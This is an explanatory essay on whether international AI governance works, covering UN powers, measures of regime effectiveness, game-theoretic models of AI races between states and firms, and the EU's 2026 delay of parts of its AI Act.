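# Is international AI governance effective? The limits of national regulation and the role of the United Nations

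## What is international AI governance, and what would count as success?

International AI governance is the set of principles, promises, standards, laws and institutions through which states, often with companies, try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) follows a United Nations report in applying the term to any initiative that addresses the risks AI poses to society or tries to harness its potential. The term therefore covers both summit declarations and regulations backed by fines.

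International AI governance is needed because AI systems cross borders more easily than laws do. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it over the internet in almost every other. If the company publishes the model's trained parameters, which makes it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy, alter it and remove its safeguards. A fraudster in a second country can then use such a copy against victims in a third, but each country's police and courts have power mainly on their own territory. A government can set conditions for foreign firms that want to sell in its market, but it has much less power over someone abroad who runs a downloaded model.

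Few countries can build such systems. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no such data centres, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). Most governments therefore live with the effects of systems they did not help shape.

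### Five kinds of rule, from principles to treaties

Shared principles have the least legal force. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI, the first document on AI agreed between governments. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries support it. These governments have made a political promise to do their best, but they face no legal penalty if they do nothing.

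Voluntary commitments tend to be more specific, and many of them come from firms. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which a handful of companies build. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its framework, but no court will force it to. Lawyers call such principles and commitments soft law.

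Technical standards turn a phrase such as "manage the risks" into steps that an engineer or auditor can follow. ISO and the IEC, two international bodies that write industrial standards, published one for AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, in 2023. Firms may ignore such a standard unless a large customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute. Because this can happen, companies and governments put real effort into the drafting.

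National law binds people and companies directly, and regulators and courts enforce it. The best-known AI example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. As an EU regulation, it works like national law in every member state, and it also covers foreign providers whose systems have effects inside the Union.

A treaty binds states to one another. The first treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Countries have been able to sign it since September 2024, but a signature only signals an intention, and the legal duty begins with ratification. In October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page of the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the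 EU in May 2026. The treaty takes effect at least three months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, so on that record it did not yet bind anyone.

The legal rank of a rule does not reliably predict how much it will affect companies. Treaties create duties between states, and they affect a company only once a government has turned them into domestic rules. When the EU ratified the convention, for example, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act, which was already law. A modest technical standard that every large buyer demands may well change engineers' daily work more than a treaty does in its first years.

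### What the United Nations can legally do

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Article 10 of the *UN Charter*, the organisation's founding treaty, allows the Assembly to discuss almost any question and "make recommendations" to members, but the Assembly cannot legislate for them. As the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect points out, it does have the advantage that no single state can veto its decisions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. The objectors could not block the draft, but they would not have to act on it if the full Assembly adopted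 it.

The Assembly can also set up bodies, though this does not guarantee them funding. In August 2025, its resolution 79/325 created the Scientific Panel, 40 experts who assess evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting open to all member states. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN allocated no new regular funds for the Dialogue, which has to rely on voluntary contributions and help from existing organisations.

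The Security Council has much greater powers. *Binding or Not?* (2024), an article on the legal status of Council resolutions, explains that Article 25 of the Charter obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes to act. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a proposal unless it is procedural. Companies based in the United States and China run most of the world's AI data centres. A binding Council decision on frontier AI could pass only if both countries supported it or abstained.

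States can instead negotiate a treaty through the UN. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention normally sets out general duties and creates institutions, leaving detailed obligations to later agreements. It binds only the states that ratify it, so a country with a large AI industry could stay out.

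The remaining bodies are specialised agencies. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, and Golpayegani and colleagues report that 193 countries have committed to it. States apply it voluntarily, and it offers companies only ethical guidance. The ITU writes technical standards, which it also calls recommendations, and these become compulsory only where a country writes them into its own law. Only governments, not these agencies, can order an AI company to test a model or withdraw it.

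### Output, outcome and impact

Scholars of international regimes, the rules and institutions that states set up around a shared problem, have argued for decades over how to tell whether a regime works. Most separate three steps. *The Performance of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2015) defines output as the rules, policies and programmes an institution produces, outcome as the change in behaviour among those the rules target, and impact as the contribution to solving the underlying problem. In its example of an endangered species, a resolution to protect the species is output, governments carrying out the resolution is outcome, and the effect on the number of animals is impact.

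For AI, outputs include a General Assembly resolution, a new panel or a signed declaration. An outcome would be a company delaying a release because a required test revealed a danger, or a ministry dropping a system it would otherwise have bought. Impact would be fewer people defrauded, fewer successful cyberattacks or more patients correctly diagnosed in places short of doctors.

Meetings belong to the first step. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance*, an article on environmental rules, lists organised meetings as output alongside regulations, certificates and reports. The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. That figure measures interest, but it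 does not show whether any firm or government has since acted differently. Camelli and de Mooij counted 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025, and their count does not show this either.

Treaty signatures are also output. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024, under President Biden. President Trump later told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. In October 2026, the Dutch register still listed the US signature, but no ratification.

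Tallberg and colleagues make a reasonable case for measuring output. An organisation controls what it adopts, but not the domestic politics, weak bureaucracies or economic crises that may keep its members from following through. It seems unfair to mark down a human rights committee because governments go on torturing people. Output is also easier to count and compare. But they accept that output is seldom enough to show that an institution solves problems, and that it is better seen as a probable precondition. Output is enough for comparing the productivity of two organisations, but finding out whether AI rules protect anybody requires looking at what happens after the rules are adopted, and there is less evidence about that.

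### What would have happened anyway?

Even a clear change in behaviour is little proof that a rule worked, because the change might have happened anyway. Sprinz and Helm (1999), in *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes*, take up the older question of whether the environment is better "because of the institution". Answering it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the institution.

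They place a regime's results on a scale between two points. At the lower end, each country looks after itself. It cuts its pollution only until a further cut would cost more than the damage it would spare that country. At the upper end, the collective optimum, each country also counts the damage that its pollution does to everybody else, and so cuts further. The regime's score is the share of the distance between the two that it has covered:

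effectiveness = (actual result − result with no regime) ÷ (best collective result − result with no regime)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that some harm would cost the world 100 a year without any agreement and 40 under the best possible one. If it costs 70 with the actual agreement, the agreement has achieved a reduction of 30 out of a possible 60, so its score is one half. If the harm would have cost 70 even without the agreement, the score would be zero, regardless of how many states had signed.

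Compliance can also be a misleading measure of success. In *Intergovernmental Institutions*, a review of research on environmental agreements, Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues explain that states negotiate terms that suit them and then join the agreements that suit them. A state that follows the rules may therefore only be doing what it wanted to do from the start. Similarly, an AI company that has always tested its models can sign a pledge to test them and comply without changing its behaviour. The researchers recommend watching the important laggards, since the countries that pushed for an agreement would probably have improved without it.

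It is hard to isolate the effect of an international agreement. In Europe, air pollution may have fallen because of the convention on cross-border air pollution, because of EU directives, or because of both. Most of the statistical studies in the review found that the convention's protocols had little effect on emissions. Case studies of environmental agreements often reach more favorable conclusions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this is partly because statistical studies estimate the average effect over all members, while case studies look for influence on particular states.

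In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal answer objections to the scoring method from the political scientist Oran Young. Young argued that the lower point assumes the worst about how states would behave without a regime, which makes the regime look more effective than it is. He also argued that the underlying models leave out forces such as technological change. Hovi and his colleagues call the first objection overstated, since states can coordinate to some extent without a regime. They largely accept the second but reply that every theory in political science leaves things out.

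The second complaint is stronger for AI than it was for acid rain. Sulphur emissions are measured in tonnes, and experts could estimate their future course. Nobody has a comparable unit for the harm that AI does, and the technology changes so fast that a forecast of the world without a given rule may be out of date within a year. A precise score is therefore not yet possible. The comparison is still useful because it requires anyone who credits a treaty or a summit with some improvement to say what else might have caused it.

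### Success by whose standard?

Young also objected that the "best collective result" is itself open to dispute. Governments have different goals for AI governance, and they would disagree about what the upper end of the scale looks like even if they had perfect data.

Safety is the goal of Singapore's proposal and of UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks under independent oversight. Success on safety would mean fewer accidents, less misuse and a lower chance of catastrophe.

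Many developing countries care at least as much about access and development: computing power, data, skills and a share of the economic gains. EJIL: Talk! compared the statements that governments and groups submitted to the Global Dialogue and identified universal access to AI as the only recurring theme on which the meeting might deliver commitments.

The same comparison showed a split over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay asked for AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represent most of the developing world, did not mention human rights, and neither did the statements of Japan and Türkiye.

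Security adds competing aims, because governments want to limit the dangers of AI in war but also to keep up with their rivals. In the speech in which he rejected global control, Trump said that the United States would seek to keep its lead in AI "safely and responsibly". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the same session that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and be able to audit the systems it uses. A government that regards global control as a threat would count the failure of a proposed world regulator as a success.

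One measure can therefore succeed by one standard and fail by another. A programme that put capable open-weight models into universities in a hundred poorer countries would do well on access but might do badly on safety, because criminals could download the same files. A strict international licence for new models could improve safety but restrict access. The Council of Europe's treaty excludes national defence, so even if every signatory ratified and followed it, it could do a good deal for human rights but almost nothing about an arms race.

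## Why might looser rules abroad undercut a country's own AI rules?

A country that adopts strict AI rules bears most of the cost itself. Its government must pay for regulators, and its companies may spend more on testing or launch their products later. Some of the benefit goes to people in other countries, while some of the danger still comes from places where the rules do not apply. Governments know this, so they set their own rules partly in response to what others do, which scholars call regulatory competition.

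*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a trade-off that such competition creates. When countries' rules differ, companies can choose the most lenient, a practice lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. But if each country insists on its own rules for everyone who does business there, companies face different demands that may conflict. Common rules would avoid both problems. The three scholars expect groups of countries with similar interests to try to agree on such rules, but they also expect conflicting interests to push governments toward isolation.

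### Four ways looser rules abroad can weaken a rule at home

The most familiar worry is that developers will leave. A company might move its headquarters to a country with fewer rules, or move only the training of its models. This is called leakage, where the activity continues outside the regulator's reach. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects such warnings. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development toward places with minimal oversight, and it told the British government that companies consider ease of compliance when they decide where to train. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, so its warnings are weak evidence of what companies would do. In a survey that Abiri cites, 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the group that ran it pointed to shortages of skilled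 staff and growth capital.

A government can reduce this threat by regulating what companies sell in its market, wherever they do their work. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some scholars see the EU AI Act's application to foreign providers as an attempt to stop developers from escaping the law by moving. Differences can remain even among countries that share a law. EU member states run their own regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that providers will look for the one with the most favourable terms.

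Products built under looser rules can also enter a country as software inside imported machines, as online services or as open-weight models. Market rules can cover imports and online services, and some foreign firms follow EU rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making separate products (the Brussels effect). But when someone downloads an open-weight model, there is no seller at the border to regulate. Abiri reports that about two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 (large models on which other products run) were open source. Rules about how a company trains its models are harder to apply to foreign products than rules about what the products do, because an inspector who has only the finished model cannot easily tell how carefully its developer worked.

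An AI model can harm people in a country even if that country has banned it and nobody there uses it. Criminals abroad could use a poorly safeguarded model to break into a hospital's network, or terrorists could use one to develop a pathogen. The victims' country could not stop them with import controls or rules for local companies.

Finally, governments may loosen their own rules for fear of falling behind a rival, even if no company moves abroad. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual states, but it did not become law. Supporters said that without the ban America would lose the race to China. Chinese regulators dropped blanket licensing from the draft of their 2023 rules on generative AI, partly to support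 the industry, and some critics see the same motive in the EU's delay of parts of its AI Act. There will be a race to the bottom if each government that loosens its rules gives another a reason to do the same.

### A game between two states

The strength of these pressures depends on who gains from loose rules and who is harmed by them, as a simple game with invented numbers shows. States A and B each choose strict or loose AI rules. Loose rules bring a state a gain of 4, for example from investment and faster growth, but the AI built under them causes some harm at home and a harm of 3 in the other state. Each cell below gives A's result and then B's.

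| Choices | Harm at home is 3 | Harm at home is 5 | Harm at home is 5, and being strict alone costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A loose, B strict | 1 and −3 | −1 and −3 | −1 and −5 |
| Both loose | −2 and −2 | −4 and −4 | −4 and −4 |

When the harm at home is 3, state A gains 4 and loses 3 by loosening its rules, so it comes out 1 ahead whatever state B does. If B is strict, A gets 1 instead of 0. If B is loose, A gets −2 instead of −3. A ignores the harm it does to B, and B reasons the same way, so both loosen their rules and end up at −2 when both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Informal promises will not solve it, because each state gains by breaking them. The states need a binding deal, with a penalty for loosening that is greater than the 1 they would gain.

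When the harm at home rises to 5, a state that loosens its rules loses 1 more than it gains, again whatever the other does. Both states therefore choose strict rules out of self-interest, without a deal. This works only if both face that much harm at home. If A would suffer 5 from its own loose rules but B only 3, A stays strict, B loosens, and A still suffers the harm of 3 that comes across the border.

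The last column adds a loss of 2 for a state that is strict while its rival is loose, because the rival pulls ahead in trade or military power. Each state now does best by copying the other. If B is strict, A prefers strict rules (0 against −1), but if B is loose, A prefers loose ones (−4 against −5). It is stable for both states to be strict or for both to be loose, although everyone is better off when both are strict. With these numbers, a state should choose strict rules if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so too. The two governments need mutual assurance, meaning good reasons for each to believe that the other is holding back, but they do not need to punish each other.

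People who argue about AI races often disagree about which column best describes the world. Those who think dangerous AI would mainly hurt the country that builds it will see little need for a treaty, while those who think the winner of the race takes everything will doubt that a treaty is possible.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known formal model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and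 otherwise works safely.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the simplest case, in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when

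s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less caution. A higher μ leads to more, because a team that differs greatly from its rivals in skill gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and his colleagues expected those results. They were more surprised by the effect of information. Suppose that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and that the possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution (μ = 2). Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

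| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about capability is dangerous here because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving the enmity between them lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

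However, adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than caution. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know about each other than only about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects, and they suggest that secrecy may sometimes be safer than openness.

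These results depend on the strong assumptions that teams choose once and cannot react to each other, that precautions always slow teams down, and that only the winner's caution matters. They also assume, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster is equally bad for every team.

### How later models changed the picture

Later researchers dropped some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues spread the race over many rounds, in which safe developers use more resources and move more slowly. The number of rounds determines whether the finish is near or far. Only the careless developer bears the risk in their model, so it resembles a product that ruins its maker more than a catastrophe that everyone shares.

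*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played a race of this type in pairs, picking safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned the player more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted more caution when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those in front. The researchers had not registered these last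 analyses in advance, and results from volunteers in a game may not apply to governments. Still, the players behaved more like the states in the last column of the table, which copy each other, than like states that loosen their rules whatever the other does.

Knowing what a rival is doing can make a race safer as well as more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm carries on regardless of its rival. Once the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if, and only if, the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If they find out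 too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain.

In Armstrong's model, teams use information only to learn how close their rivals are, while in this one a firm can use it to stop without being left behind. But more transparency does not always help here either, because a firm that is only moderately confident that its rival is rational may wait for the rival to stop first if it can get news faster.

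Chief executives have described their situation in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. They study simple equilibria, in which firms react only to the current state of the race. Racing is the only such equilibrium when risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable at middling risk, and only restraint survives at high risk. If both firms start level with safety research, they do better by keeping pace with it than by racing when the danger outweighs the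 extra profit from running ahead. This happens when the danger exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed and α − β is how fast both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Even then, in the middle range, they can remain stuck in a race that hurts them both. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them.

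Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much difference a common rule would make. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. One company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between a common rule and lone restraint is more informative than the exact percentages. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits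 but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

Gan also finds that the race would slow to the coordinated pace if every company published all its findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, open releases come late and leave things out, and they also reach foreign rivals. Openness could therefore weaken one country's rules even if it could slow a race between companies.

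Two recent papers disagree about whether danger alone can stop a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If a state considers losing control of AI much worse than losing the race, pausing is in its own interest. If it sees less difference between the two, the result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains and how certain success seems. Three of the model's four possible situations resemble the columns of the table: both states race, both pause, or each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the fourth, the leader pauses for safety while the laggard races to overtake it. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which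 campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the assumptions for themselves.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the disaster may be if the winner gains a large advantage and everybody shares the disaster. The two-state game suggests how both conclusions can be right. Harm that a state will suffer whatever it does doesn't affect its decision, however large the harm, so a great danger makes a state hold back only if holding back reduces the danger. The United States or China could expect its own pause to do that, but a country without frontier developers could not.

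### Which harms can a country regulate alone?

Many AI harms fall mainly on the country that permits them. If police arrest people because of faulty face recognition, or a welfare office uses a biased program to cut benefits, the victims usually live nearby. Police forces and welfare offices also cannot move abroad to avoid strict rules. A government that imposes such rules on them gets most of the benefit, as in the middle column of the table, and has little reason to wait for other countries.

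China offers some evidence that rivalry does not weaken rules of this kind. When its regulators eased their 2023 draft, they dropped the general licence and an unrealistic demand that all AI output be accurate, but kept the content rules, the security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri concludes that China's loosening was narrow and mainly protected the speed of development. The Communist Party cares about controlling what people in China read, and it kept that control while competing with the United States.

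Even when the people behind fraud and faked videos are abroad, a country can require its banks to check payments and its social media platforms to label content. These rules will not stop the crime, but they may reduce the damage.

Engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system could harm almost everyone, wherever the AI was developed. A country's strict rules remove only the danger from its own developers. Most countries have no frontier developers, so strict rules on frontier training would bind nobody there, and these countries depend on what the United States and China do.

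### Do safety rules really slow a developer down?

Rivals gain from looser rules only if strict rules hold companies back, and Abiri argues that strict rules often do not. IBM reports that common standards for recording where data comes from cut by 58 percent the time it needs to clear outside data for use. Firms in Britain's sandbox for financial technology received authorization 40 percent faster than through the regulator's usual process. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms gave it fee revenue and fixed deadlines.

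These examples show that companies move faster under good regulation than under bad regulation, but not that they move faster than they would with no regulation. Drug companies would reach the market sooner without any review, and IBM's figure concerns data handling, not tests for dangerous abilities. Abiri's Chinese example is more relevant. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators assessed its security. Later, once the paperwork had become standard, most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks. So rules can cause real delay, but much of it may come from confusion in the first years.

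Abiri also argues that the lead a country might gain has little value, because rivals soon catch up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If a lead lasts only months, gaining it does not justify giving up safety rules.

This argument weakens if AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A rival three months behind at the finish would have covered only half the scale. But a rule may cause only a modest delay. In the same model, cutting research's share of computing power from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish by about four months. Testing a model before release would usually require much less than that. Abiri is probably right about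 most rules for ordinary AI products, but a firm limit on frontier research would slow a country down, and a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if its rivals ignored the limit.

### "The rival will do it anyway"

People who oppose AI rules often say that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. This argument can be sincere and reasonable. In the first column of the table, a state always does better with loose rules, and in the last column it does better with them whenever its rival also has loose rules.

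Anthropic acted on this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training models if their abilities ran too far ahead of its safety work. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which, if a careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now promises some measures whatever others do, and stricter ones only if it can be confident that its main competitors are taking them too. It also asks countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

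Companies that simply want fewer rules can use the same argument. In its 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a global competition. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. Companies know far more than officials about their own technology and their rivals', so a government may struggle to tell when they are exaggerating.

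If someone opposes domestic AI rules because a rival country's are looser, one fair test is to ask whether they would accept a rule that also bound the rival. If fear of the rival is their real objection, a reliable common rule should remove it. Someone who would still oppose that rule must have another reason.

That reason may still be sincere. US officials have argued, as Abiri reports, that authoritarian competitors would ignore strict limits on frontier models, and have preferred to restrict exports of advanced chips. A government that expects its rival to sign an agreement and cheat expects to be the only one following strict rules, which is the worst position in the table. Its objection therefore depends partly on whether anyone could detect the cheating. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the wider view that a country should avoid slowing its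 own developers and try to slow its competitors'. They dispute this view on grounds of national self-interest.

Amodei's position has moved toward a common slowdown. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk can keep up, although he also wrote that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Critics responded within days. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made the familiar objection that slowing down would help China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial pressure was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may sincerely fear the race and also profit from a rule that keeps its challengers behind.

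## Have national AI rules weakened under competition, or have they spread?

National AI rules have both weakened and spread, sometimes through changes to the same law. In the last week of July 2026, the European Union postponed the largest part of its AI Act, and a week later it gained the power to fine the world's biggest AI developers under another part. Neither event alone shows the effect of competition. A government that loosens a rule has usually heard complaints from its own companies, warnings from other governments and reports of administrative problems at the same time, and it can choose which to give as its reason.

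### The EU's delay

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or serve as safety components in medical devices. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

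The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that changed the timetable, in November 2025. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties had been due to apply.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
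|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes for testing AI products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-made content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse images | none | 2 December 2026 |
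| Commission's enforcement against general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The Omnibus changed obligations as well as dates. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which will get AI requirements through a separate product law. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a change in the other direction, which gives the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, a larger enforcement role.

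EU legislators' official reason for the delay, given in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule, so keeping the original date would have raised costs without good cause. The evidence supports them. More than a year before the deadline, *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that standards were running late and that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, wanted them in place before the rules applied. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which lobbies for the technology industry, also warned in February 2026 that the standards would not be ready. Under the original date, companies would have had to prove that they met requirements nobody had yet turned into engineering steps.

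Late standards cannot be the only explanation, though. They were already late in July 2025, when Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Four months later, the Commission proposed a pause. Late standards also do not explain why legislators softened the duty on staff training, a change they justified by citing the burden on smaller firms.

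Fear of falling behind was an open motive. The Cypriot minister who chaired the talks called the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU, where member governments vote. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* notes that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had called for suspending the high-risk rules. In February 2025, the EU had also dropped a planned directive that would have helped consumers sue over harm from AI. Officials denied that American pressure was the reason, and Gülen (2025) reports that they cited competitiveness instead.

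The United States did put pressure on Europe. Fortune (2025) reports that Vice President J.D. Vance warned Europe in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. According to Verdict, the US Mission to the EU lobbied against the code of practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and Trump threatened tariffs over European digital rules he considered discriminatory. Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025) reported the Commission's reply that EU legislation was not for a third country to decide. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that a threat of tariffs can shape European choices without a direct order.

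That kind of influence is hard to trace, so the content of the law is better evidence than its timing. Washington had objected to the code for general-purpose models, but the Omnibus did not change the rules for those models or the date when enforcement begins. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Germany had pushed for exemptions for industrial AI on behalf of manufacturers such as Siemens. The Omnibus included an exemption for machinery. Czechia had asked for a two-year delay. American companies also gain from the later dates, and pressure from Washington may have made the decision easier, but European governments and firms wanted most of these changes for their own reasons.

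Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which criticizes the Act as too strict, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has mainly gained time. But the delay may have lasting effects because of how the Act treats older products. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new duties. An employer could still be using a hiring tool exempted this way years after December 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that the timetable therefore rewards companies for selling their riskier systems early.

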